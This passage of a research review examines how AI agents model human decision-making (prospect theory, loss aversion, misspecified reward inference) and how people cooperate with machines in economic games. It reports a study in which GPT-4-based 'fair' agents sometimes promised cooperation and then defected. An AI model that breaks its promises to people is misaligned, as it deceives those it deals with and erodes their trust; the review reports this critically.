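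In Matching Pennies and Ochs' game, every action leads to a payoff of 0 if the opponent replies perfectly, so the actions are tied and the Aware Human picks at random. This happens to give the equilibrium in Matching Pennies but not in Ochs' game, because a row player facing an opponent who plays Left half the time would average 2 from Top and only 0.5 from Bottom.

In the test based on Crawford's counterexample, Waldner and colleagues used a version of the matrix in which Bottom is dominated, so standard theory predicts fixed actions for everybody. All pairings did end in fixed actions, and they took this as confirmation that prospect-theory players can't reach the mixed equilibrium. They put the same result between two AIs down to noise in the learning, but the AIs were probably just playing the game correctly.

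### Other simulations with loss-averse learners

Waldner and colleagues describe their study as the first of mixed populations in two-player games with two actions each. Earlier simulations had put prospect-theory learners and payoff maximisers together in larger games.

Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*, simulated four agents who each chose a level of involvement with the others of 0, 1 or 2. Each agent received a payoff of about 0.5, plus its own level times the others' average level times a number between −2.5 and 2.5 that depended on the current situation. If the others averaged 1, an agent at level 2 gained 4 when that number was 2 and lost 4 when it was −2. An agent at level 0 received only the 0.5.

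The more loss-averse an agent was, the more often it chose level 0, including when one loss-averse agent played with three risk-neutral ones. Ghaemi and colleagues call this social isolation. They designed the game to make loss aversion visible, and loss-averse agents would be expected to avoid a gamble centred on zero, so the result mainly shows that their learning method works. They compared the agents' choices but not their earnings. An agent that withdraws lowers the stakes for everyone else. If one of an agent's three neighbours drops from level 2 to 0 while the others stay at 2, their average level falls from 2 to 1.33.

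Ghaemi and colleagues also note that nobody has tested which describes people better in a game with many rounds: applying prospect theory to each step or only to the final total. The difference can be large, as the earlier gamble on +3 or −2 shows. Someone with standard parameters and a reference point of zero who judges each gamble separately will turn it down ten times in a row. If they judge the total from all ten, the chance of a loss is only 17% and the package is worth about +1.2 in prospect-theory terms, so they will accept it.

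Models differ in where they apply prospect theory. Ghaemi and colleagues applied it at every step. Borkar and Chandak's *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning* (2021) models a single learner and distorts future rewards within the learning update, whereas the Learning Human distorts values only when it chooses.

In *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans*, Lalmohammed, Gupta and colleagues (2025) worked with total rewards. Their method combines a critic that learns to predict payoffs with an actor that adjusts its behaviour to raise the critic's prediction. They mention an earlier multi-agent algorithm by Danis and colleagues (2023), in which Q-learners with prospect-theory preferences share weights.

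The most relevant test by Lalmohammed and colleagues was an auction with three prospect-theory bidders and three risk-neutral ones. Each bidder privately valued the item at between 0 and 100, and the highest bidder won and paid their bid. The prospect-theory bidders most often bid close to the maximum of 100. They earned more than the others at first, because they won often, but their average earnings later fell below zero. The researchers see this as reproducing the overbidding that an earlier study attributed to prospect theory.

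That interpretation is hard to accept. With six bidders and evenly spread values, a risk-neutral bidder in equilibrium bids five sixths of their value. Overbidding usually means bidding more than that but less than the item is worth. Someone who bids 100 for an item worth 50 either loses the auction and gets nothing or wins it and loses 50. Bidding 50 would guarantee a payoff of zero, so no degree of loss aversion or probability distortion makes the higher bid attractive if gains and losses are measured from zero.

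The learning method is a more likely explanation. In its main form, the critic learns ordinary expected payoffs, and the method multiplies the actor's adjustment by a positive number that depends on the prospect-theory value of recent results. Because the number is positive, it changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction, so in this form prospect theory affects how fast the agents learn and not what they are trying to achieve. Lalmohammed and colleagues also describe versions in which the critic's target uses prospect-theory values, which would change the agents' goals.

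The same doubt applies to the other games. In a predator-prey chase, standard parameters slowed learning and lowered the predator's average reward. In a cooperative game where agents had to spread out over several landmarks, the same parameters sped up early learning but left the final result about the same. Stronger loss aversion led to much worse coverage. Letting agents change their own parameters every ten episodes made learning unstable.

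A more promising line of work starts from human data. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Behavioral Economics* gives agents risk aversion and a limited ability to find the best action (bounded rationality), an idea similar to quantal response. Unlike Nash equilibria, the resulting equilibria are practical to compute in every matrix game, and they capture how people play in several two-player games. They are therefore a better-tested basis for a simulated human than the Learning Human, although fitting people's play in general is different from predicting how they will respond to a learning machine.

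### What a test with people would need

A test with real participants would have to use games in which the theories disagree, and Ochs' game is an unusually clear example. Suppose the agent plays Left 16% of the time and the participants, who choose the row, know this. Top gives them a 16% chance of 4 points, worth 0.64 on average, and Bottom gives them an 84% chance of 1 point, worth 0.84. A payoff maximiser picks Bottom. So does a risk-averse person, because Bottom is safer, and an inequity-averse person with average parameters, because Top more often leaves only the agent with a prize. Quantal response predicts that people will make mistakes but still choose Bottom more than half the time.

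Prospect theory with a reference point of zero predicts Top, because people overweight the 16% chance. If most participants chose Top, the result would be hard to explain with the other models. If most chose Bottom, the result would count against this version of the theory, but not against a version in which people measure outcomes from the payoff they expect, which also predicts Bottom. An experimenter would therefore need to measure participants' expectations independently.

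The same people should also price some ordinary gambles beforehand, so that the experimenter can predict each person's choice from their own parameters instead of those of 25 graduate students. Most of the evidence for prospect theory comes from experiments with stated odds, so it would make sense to tell some participants how often the agent makes each move and let others learn this by playing.

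A learning agent is harder to test. With a step size of 0.01, its estimate of an action's value moves only about 40% of the way to the true value after 50 tries, and few participants will play more than a hundred rounds. The experimenter can train the agent first and freeze it, as Werner did with his pricing algorithm, or use a faster learner. In either case, some participants should play against another person, and the agent should also play against a simulated payoff maximiser for the same number of rounds. Without these comparisons, the experimenter could not tell whether unusual results came from people's preferences, the agent's training or people's attitude to machines.

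Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, ran online experiments in which people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against learning algorithms, some built to mimic humans and others to maximise profit. The kind of opponent and its strategy both affected how much people cooperated. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithms. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test of prospect theory, which doesn't change the prediction for a single round, but the same comparison of opponents would work in Ochs' game or the Stag Hunt.

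Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, studied simulated and real participants in situations where people and AI are not fully cooperative. They looked at personality traits and features of the AI rather than loss aversion. Researchers could also use both kinds of participants in mixed-motive games, publishing the simulated humans' choices before any person plays and then counting how many match the choices people make.

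## What a wrong model of the human costs

The AI in Waldner and colleagues' simulations had no explicit model of its opponent, so those runs can't show the effect of a wrong one. The harm depends on what the agent gets wrong. It may mispredict what a person will do, like the proposer who offers $1 out of $10 and gets nothing because the offer is rejected, or the security-game defender who leaves a gate open because a sensible attacker would ignore it. Or it may predict behaviour well enough but misread what the person wants, which does harm later, when the agent acts on the person's behalf or deals with them in a new situation.

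### A refusal that looks like dislike

Suppose an agent is trying to find out whether a concert ticket is worth $30 or $10 to its user. It watches the user turn down a bet with an even chance of winning the ticket or losing $20. On average, the bet gains $5 if the ticket is worth $30 to the user and loses $5 if it is worth $10. The agent assumes the user is noisily rational, choosing by the logit formula over expected payoffs with a precision of 0.2 per dollar. It therefore expects the user to refuse 27% of the time if the ticket is worth $30 and 73% of the time if it is worth $10. If the agent starts with even odds and sees five refusals in a row, it will be 99% sure that the ticket is worth $10.

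In fact the user values the ticket at $30 but feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains. To them the bet is worth half of 30 minus half of 45, or −7.5, so they refuse 82% of the time. A loss-averse person who valued the ticket at $10 would refuse 97% of the time, so five refusals would raise an agent's confidence in the $10 figure only from 50% to 70% if it knew about the loss aversion. Over a longer record, that agent would notice that the user sometimes accepts and would settle on $30, while an agent that didn't know about the loss aversion would become more confident in $10.

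The agent's predictions won't reveal the mistake if it also adjusts the precision to fit the data. With a precision of 0.3 and an estimated ticket value of $10, it predicts a refusal rate of 82%, which matches the observed rate. But if it then has to give the user either the ticket or $20 in cash, it will choose the cash. The ticket is worth $30 to the user, so they will be $10 worse off.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

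In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan measured this kind of damage with simulated people, whose true goals they knew. They altered an ideal planner's calculation one part at a time to produce people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, noisy, loss-averse and so on. A simulated robot then watched up to 30 steps of a person's behaviour in small random environments and tried to infer which of 64 possible reward functions that person had.

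When the robot knew the person's bias, the bias sometimes helped it learn. In a driving task with four possible goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing whatever their goal, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The robot learned about as much from watching this driver as it would from the answer to one yes-or-no question. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it would have from a perfectly rational person.

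In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot that treated biased people as noisily rational could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. This wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases did when the robot knew about them. The robot could often cope with the right bias at the wrong strength, and even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was better than assuming noisy rationality. So getting the strength of a bias wrong usually did less harm than using the wrong kind of model. Loss aversion never made it easier for the robot to infer what people wanted, and the simulations left out the probability weighting that prospect theory adds.

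Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, worked out how accurate a human model needs to be. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the person's true reward function and θ̃ the numbers that the agent infers. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})\big]$$

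The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with their true preferences, averaged over the situations they meet. Halving this divergence therefore halves the greatest error the agent can expect to make about the reward. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on preferences. The condition is roughly that an action which loses appeal as some reward rises must not regain it as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

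Without the condition, a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference. Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, and those who like high numbers tend to pick high ones. The agent sees someone pick 0.9 and infers that they like high numbers. But people who like low numbers are enormously more likely than the model predicts to pick a number extremely close to 0.9. That range is so narrow that they still seldom pick a number in it, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Yet someone who picks exactly 0.9 probably likes low numbers.

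Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, because the quirk has to be exactly where the agent looks. They found no such case in their experiments. In one, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the agent's model of the players from near-perfect play towards how these people actually flew, its estimate of their intended landing site improved steadily.

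The bound is less reassuring for an agent that can rely only on its own predictions. In the ticket example, the agent with a precision of 0.3 predicts the refusals perfectly. But its model also implies that someone who values the ticket at $30 would refuse 18% of the time, when the true figure is 82%. The bound depends on the gap between those two figures, which the agent can't calculate without already knowing what the ticket is worth to the user. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward function, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors.

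An agent can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

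In simulations of routes across a grid containing lava, Freedman and colleagues found that the harm from misjudging a person's options varied greatly. When the robot's list of options and the person's both included the best route, the errors roughly cancelled out over many cases. The results were worst when the best route was closed to the person and the person also had options missing from the robot's list. The robot then lost an average of 2.06 points compared with a robot that knew the person's options, and 24.7 in the worst case. When the robot's list included everything the person could do, the average loss was 0.23. The median loss was zero in both conditions, so a few large losses account for the averages.

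The disasters happened because the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. The simulated person could take only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared this with shorter, safer routes that the person couldn't take, and concluded that they wanted to walk a long way through lava. A bargaining agent could make the same mistake about a tenant who accepts a high rent because no other landlord allows dogs. If it assumes that the tenant could have gone elsewhere, it will conclude that they accepted the rent because they love the flat.

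### When the agent has interests of its own

All three studies concern one person, usually simulated, acting alone while an agent tries to learn their goals. If the agent's only purpose is to help, a misreading harms the person, and the agent has reason to correct it. In a mixed-motive game, either side can lose from the mistake. Suppose the agent that thinks the ticket is worth $10 to the user is selling it. It asks a little under $10, and the user gets a $30 ticket for less than a third of its value to them. The seller would have asked for nearly $30 if it had read the user correctly, and would have lost the sale if it had put the value at $40.

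People who know this have a reason to mislead the agent. Someone who plans to buy the ticket can lower the seller's estimate by refusing bets they would have liked to take. Their choices are then moves in the game as well as evidence about their preferences. None of the simulated people in the studies above behaved like this.

A person can gain by misleading an agent that works for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses repeated games in which each user reports their preferences to a learning agent, and the agents then play one another. Each agent minimises regret according to the payoffs its user reported. Advertisers already use a similar arrangement when they enter their valuations into software that bids for them.

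In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs ½ to make. If both firms report this cost honestly to their agents, each agent ends up producing 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, that agent produces 1/4, which is too much for the true cost, but the other firm's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The dishonest firm earns 1/32, or 12.5% more than before, and the honest firm's profit falls by 44%. If both firms misreport as well as they can, each reports a cost of 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had been honest. The firms' choice of what to tell their agents is therefore much like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

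The agent needs the false report because it takes the other agent's behaviour as given. People exploited the same weakness in Dürsch and colleagues' learning programs.

The lie works differently in games with a mixed equilibrium, where each player's behaviour has to keep the other indifferent. Take a heads-or-tails game in which one user wins 2 if both agents pick heads, wins 1 if both pick tails and loses 1 if they differ. With honest reports, the other agent picks heads two fifths of the time and this user averages 0.20. If the user reports that the win of 2 is worth only 1, the other agent comes to pick heads half the time, and the user's average rises to 0.33. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in games of this type, when both users misreport optimally, each gets only what they would have got by reporting honestly. In another of their examples, misreporting leaves both users better off.

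So a person may do better with an agent that has a wrong model of what they want, if the error changes how others play. The prospect-theory human in Ochs' game who judged outcomes against the payoff they expected gained in the same way. But these results are theoretical and assume that users can foresee how the learning will end. Few people could calculate that 3/8 is the best lie. They might still find a profitable one by trial and error, and then the preferences that users enter into such a system would be poor evidence of what they want.

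### What language models assume about people

An agent built on a language model has assumptions about people that nobody wrote down. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions by asking five models from 2024 to predict which gamble a participant would choose. The test used 9,831 choices, and at least 15 people had already faced each one.

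When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and of 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Part of the contrast arises because the model gave one definite answer for each problem, while the human figure is the share of people who chose an option. But the results were similar when the models predicted the share. Step-by-step reasoning didn't clearly improve the predictions. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but also increased its average squared error. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people do.

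Language models make a similar assumption, that people choose rationally, when they infer preferences from choices. Liu and colleagues gave them 47 observations of someone choosing among sets of objects and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. An agent like this may therefore seem perceptive to an onlooker while misreading the person it is dealing with. The agent and the onlooker might both take the refused bet as a sign that the user doesn't care for concerts.

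Whether this still holds for current models is uncertain, because most of the newer evidence is about models' own choices, not their predictions of people's choices. The two were similar in the 2024 models, and GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the expected-value rule. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models still maximise expected gains by default when the task doesn't specify a goal. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the choices of nine models largely tracked expected value. Estimates of their loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with an average of 1.955 for people in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis. However, most of the nine preferred a sure payment to a gamble with the same expected value, and prospect theory was the best fit for eight of them.

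Other results suggest that models are becoming more like people in some respects. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade instead of a routine errand. People shift in the same direction because, according to the theory Sun and colleagues were testing, a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed both of these changes in concern for quality and price, and neither larger models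 nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect of the wording.

Current models therefore don't simply choose like expected-value maximisers, though some come close. For agents that bargain with people, it matters more whether the models still expect people to choose that way. Researchers could easily find out by putting the same questions to this year's models, since the gambles and the human answers already exist.

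### Bargaining with copies of oneself

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built payoff maximisers in one trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for each of the other colours. The players take turns, three each, to offer chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or refuse. All three players gain if chips move to whoever values them most, but they disagree about the terms.

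The 216 human participants played in groups of three and kept what they gained. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of Bayesian agents and groups of language models. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every set of values the others might have and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. It assumes that others accept any trade that leaves them better off, and it rules out values that don't fit each response.

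| Players | Share of the greatest possible total gain | Typical offers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asked for more chips than they gave; often refused |
| People | 54–69% | Close to one chip for one |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Often gave more chips than they asked for; usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Small gains for the proposer, sometimes a loss |

The ranges cover games with two, three and four colours. GPT-4o did about as well as people in total but traded very differently. It often gave chips away early and then lacked them when a better trade came up. Both language models date from May 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how current ones would bargain.

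The Bayesian agents' success is even weaker evidence of how they would do against people, because the three types of player never played each other. Each Bayesian agent played only with other Bayesian agents, which accepted any profitable trade they had the chips for, however unfair, so its model of the others was correct.

The same model could go wrong when the agent plays with a person. Suppose a Bayesian agent offers two green chips, worth $1, for four blue chips that the person values at 20 cents each. The person would gain 20 cents but refuses, because giving up four chips for two looks like a bad deal. The agent concludes that blue chips are worth at least 25 cents each to this person and permanently rules out the true value. It may then offer better terms for blue chips, which the person might accept even though the agent misunderstood the refusal. But it may also waste turns trying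 to sell the person blue chips at prices they would never pay.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that frequent refusals could be harmful where reputation matters. In their game, a refusal used up only one of the proposer's three turns, and nobody could remember it the next day.

### Language models and people in the same games

Other studies from 2026 also compare how models and people play without having them play each other. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 411 people who played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs. Every program followed a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. The researchers had four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, play the same games. The strongest models won more often than people and also beat more complicated programs.

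To find out why, Wang and colleagues used an automated search to write short programs that predicted each player's next move. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both tracked the value of each move and the opponent's habits. The one for Gemini kept a more detailed record of the opponent and also learned from what other moves would have earned. These programs offer only a plausible account of the difference, because a program can predict a player well without working the way the player does. If the account is right, such a model would detect and exploit an opponent's habits faster than most people would.

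In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Their scores for coordination and strategic depth were fairly close together, but their cooperation rates ranged much more widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In earlier experiments, people cooperated about 37% of the time in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison is rough because the models played repeated games, in which players have more to gain from cooperating.

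The rates also changed between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A person who had learned to trust one version could therefore lose money after an update, because their model of the agent would be out of date.

These figures are hard to reconcile with *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of fifteen comparisons of language models with people. Teo concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, and proposes that they reproduce textbook solutions without the adjustments that limited thinking produces in humans. The review's one clear figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 65% cooperation against 37% for people, comes from GPT-3.5. Many of the other studies also used early models, and Affonso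 shows how quickly such results go out of date. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating more also means moving away from equilibrium, so a theory that allows for either is hard to refute.

Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people can also end up with a wrong model of human behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that changing a model's settings can partly reproduce the spread of human choices, but not the strategic thinking behind them. In the final round of a ten-round game, people cooperate about 10–20% of the time. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in that round 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did, although Gemini had cooperated more than half the time until then. An agent trained against Claude as a stand-in for people would therefore predict too much cooperation from them in the final round,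 and one trained against Gemini would predict none.

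## Whether people play against machines as they play against people

Many models of human play, including SearchBot's imitation network and Zhu and colleagues' neural network, are built from records of people playing each other. Using such a model in an agent assumes that people will treat the agent as they treat one another. If people behave differently once they know they are playing a machine, the model will be miscalibrated, even if it fits the original data well.

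The experiments with S#, the extortionate programs and Diplodocus can't show whether people play differently against machines, because the researchers didn't tell participants which player was a machine. In Normann and Sternberg's pricing experiment, the algorithm raised prices less when people knew about it.

### The same behaviour under two labels

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) varied whether the partner was labelled a person or an AI and kept the partner's behaviour the same. They recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States from *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). *Algorithm exploitation* had found across nine experiments that people cooperated less with AI than with other people. Each participant played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Trust game, and played it once.

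In this Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can return the trust, which gives each player 70, or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Some participants played with a person and others with an AI, and all knew which. The instructions described the AI as being developed to respond to outcomes much as people do. The AI chose at random whether to cooperate, and did so at the same rate as people in the same role.

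| Participants who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

These differences are large enough to change the best action for an agent playing first. It gets 30 points for certain if it doesn't trust the second player. If it does, it gets 70 points when the second player returns the trust and nothing otherwise, so it should trust if the chance of return is above 43%. An agent that had learned from games between Americans would put that chance at 75% and expect 52.5 points from trusting. Against Americans who knew it was a machine, it would average about 24, less than if it hadn't trusted. In Japan it would average about 39, so trusting would be the right choice.

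Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan don't exploit machines more than they exploit people, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Among Japanese participants who either moved second in the Trust game or expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 61% cooperated with the AI and 69% with a person. The difference was not significant, but by their own calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. They have better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although this was clear only in the Trust game. That difference between the countries could reflect many things, including language and economic conditions. Both sets of results are also from 2021 or earlier, before most people had talked to a chatbot.

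### Expectations and guilt

The gap between how much Americans cooperated with people and with machines was largest among second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect less cooperation from it, but that can't explain how these second players behaved.

Expectations could matter more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 59% of Americans expected a person to cooperate and 51% expected an AI to. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person but only 54% with an AI. The published percentages imply that those who expected defection cooperated about 17% of the time with either partner. Lower expectations therefore account for only 3 or 4 points of the 13-point gap in cooperation, and the rest comes from people who expected the AI to cooperate but defected anyway.

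Karpus and colleagues suggest that these people felt less guilt. After the game, participants rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Americans who had defected on a cooperative partner reported an average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a person. These ratings fit the explanation, but they show only a correlation. They also come only from people who had chosen to exploit their partner, and those who would have felt worst had probably cooperated.

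In Fehr and Schmidt's model, weaker guilt would appear as a lower β, which measures how much a player dislikes being ahead. A second player gets a utility of 100 − 100β from keeping the 100 points and 70 from returning the trust, so they return it if β is above 0.3. By this formula, 75% of American second players had a β above 0.3 when their partner was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI. Nunnari and Pozzi's mean β of 0.331 is just above the threshold, so an agent that used it for everybody would wrongly expect most Americans to return its trust. The formula also treats dislike of inequality as the only motive, although some second players may have been returning a favour.

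### Who receives the machine's payoff

In Karpus and colleagues' experiments, nobody received the AI's points. A second player who kept the 100 points took nothing from another person, so Americans might have defected against the AI while caring just as much about fairness.

Suppose a second player believes that a human will receive the machine's payoff with probability q, and doesn't mind being richer than a machine. Their effective β is then qβ. Someone with a β of 0.6 would return the trust only if q were above 50%, and someone with a β of 0.331 only if q were above about 91%. Slight doubt could therefore change the choice of someone close to the threshold.

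*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) directly tested whether people's behaviour towards a machine depends on who receives its payoff. The authors reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that the experiments differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. In their own online experiment with 1,198 people, participants who knew that a human would receive the machine's payoff showed much stronger social preferences, and returned favours more, than those who knew that nobody would. Participants who had no information about the payoff showed only weak social preferences.

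In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give the other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people were willing to share almost twice as much with a machine when a human received its payoff as when they had no information about who received it. Without that information, people tended to believe whatever suited them. Many published estimates of how people treat machines may therefore depend on whether the instructions said who received the machine's payoff.

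People sometimes cooperate less with a machine even when it acts on behalf of a human. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested this in a laboratory experiment in Spain. People were as likely to cooperate with such an agent as with a person in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, but less likely when the game was repeated a fixed number of times. They were also more likely to defect while expecting their partner to cooperate if that partner was artificial.

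The one-shot result differs from the American one, and the human beneficiary might be the reason. But the studies also differed in country and setting, as the American participants played online. Doubt about the payoff less easily explains the gap in the repeated game. People may have expected a program to be slower to retaliate, or felt less obliged to it even though a human stood to lose.

PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports on an experiment in which ChatGPT made some players' decisions but the players kept the money. Trust fell when their partners knew an AI was involved. Doubt about who would get the money can't explain this, but the partners may have expected ChatGPT to choose differently from a person, or resented players for leaving the decision to a program.

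Doubt that an AI's payoff benefits anyone can also reduce guilt, because people have less reason to feel guilty if nobody has lost anything. Yet the Japanese participants felt guilty about exploiting an AI whose points were worthless. Karpus and colleagues suggest that the participants may have imagined a human who would benefit, or cared about their reputation even with a machine. An agent's designer would want to know which explanation is right, because telling people who owns the agent would help only if they care who benefits.

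### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether an agent's character could close the gap, which they call the machine penalty. Their preregistered experiment had 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner, and the two players exchanged four short messages before choosing. If both cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

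The partners were other students or agents built on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The agents' prompts differed only in the character they described. The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff, and the cooperative one wanted both players to do well. The fair agent wanted to maximise its own payoff but also cared about fairness and its partner's feelings, though less than about its own. The prompts did not include instructions to cooperate, defect, or keep or break a promise.

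When students knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other students. The difference was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant. They cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with the cooperative agents and 0.97 less with the selfish ones.

Students cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with the fair ones. Self-interest can't explain this, because defecting earned more whatever the agent did and no pair met twice. Nor can an expectation that the agents would defect, because the cooperative agents almost always cooperated and students saw the result of every round. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone with a β above one seventh would rather cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate. This suggests the students cared less about being fair to the cooperative agents, as in the American Trust game. So people exploited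 generous machines in China too, and the Japanese result may not hold elsewhere in East Asia.

For the selfish agents, by contrast, expectations alone can explain the gap. These agents usually defected, and a person with Nunnari and Pozzi's average α and β would cooperate in this game only if they were at least 83% sure that their partner would too.

"Imperfectly fair" in the title refers to broken promises. The fair agents agreed to cooperate more often than pairs of students did, but sometimes defected afterwards. Experts who read the agents' written reasoning judged that the agents defected mostly because they feared being exploited or disliked an unequal result. The selfish agents broke most of their promises out of self-interest, and the cooperative agents kept theirs.

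Wang and colleagues argue that the fair agents succeeded because they behaved like people, who are willing to cooperate but withdraw when they expect to be exploited. Students who had played with the fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated, higher even than those of students who had played with each other. Students earned a bonus for accurate estimates, and these estimates were the best predictor of a student's own cooperation.

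However, among students with similar estimates, those playing with people cooperated at least as much as those playing with agents, and in some groups significantly more. The fair agents therefore seem to have raised the students' expectations enough to offset their reluctance to cooperate with machines, without removing it. An agent that copied only the students' overall cooperation rate would not account for that reluctance, and might lose their cooperation as soon as their expectations fell.

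Wang and colleagues also found that human cooperation was highest when agents broke a few promises and lower when they broke none or many. This pattern combines three kinds of agent with different prompts, and the researchers didn't vary promise-breaking separately, so it doesn't show that designers should make agents break promises. Students may have responded to something else in the fair agents' messages. The fair agents may also have broken more promises when their partners seemed unreliable.

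In a second version of the experiment, students knew only that a partner might be a person or a machine. The gap for cooperative agents shrank to 0.19 standard deviations and the gap for selfish agents to 0.46. The fair agents again did about as well as people. Hiding an agent's identity therefore narrows these gaps, but Wang and colleagues point out that people can see this as deception.

Other experiments narrowed the gap openly. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a repeated public goods game, in which contributions to a common pot benefit the whole group. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines, but only allowing both eliminated the gap.

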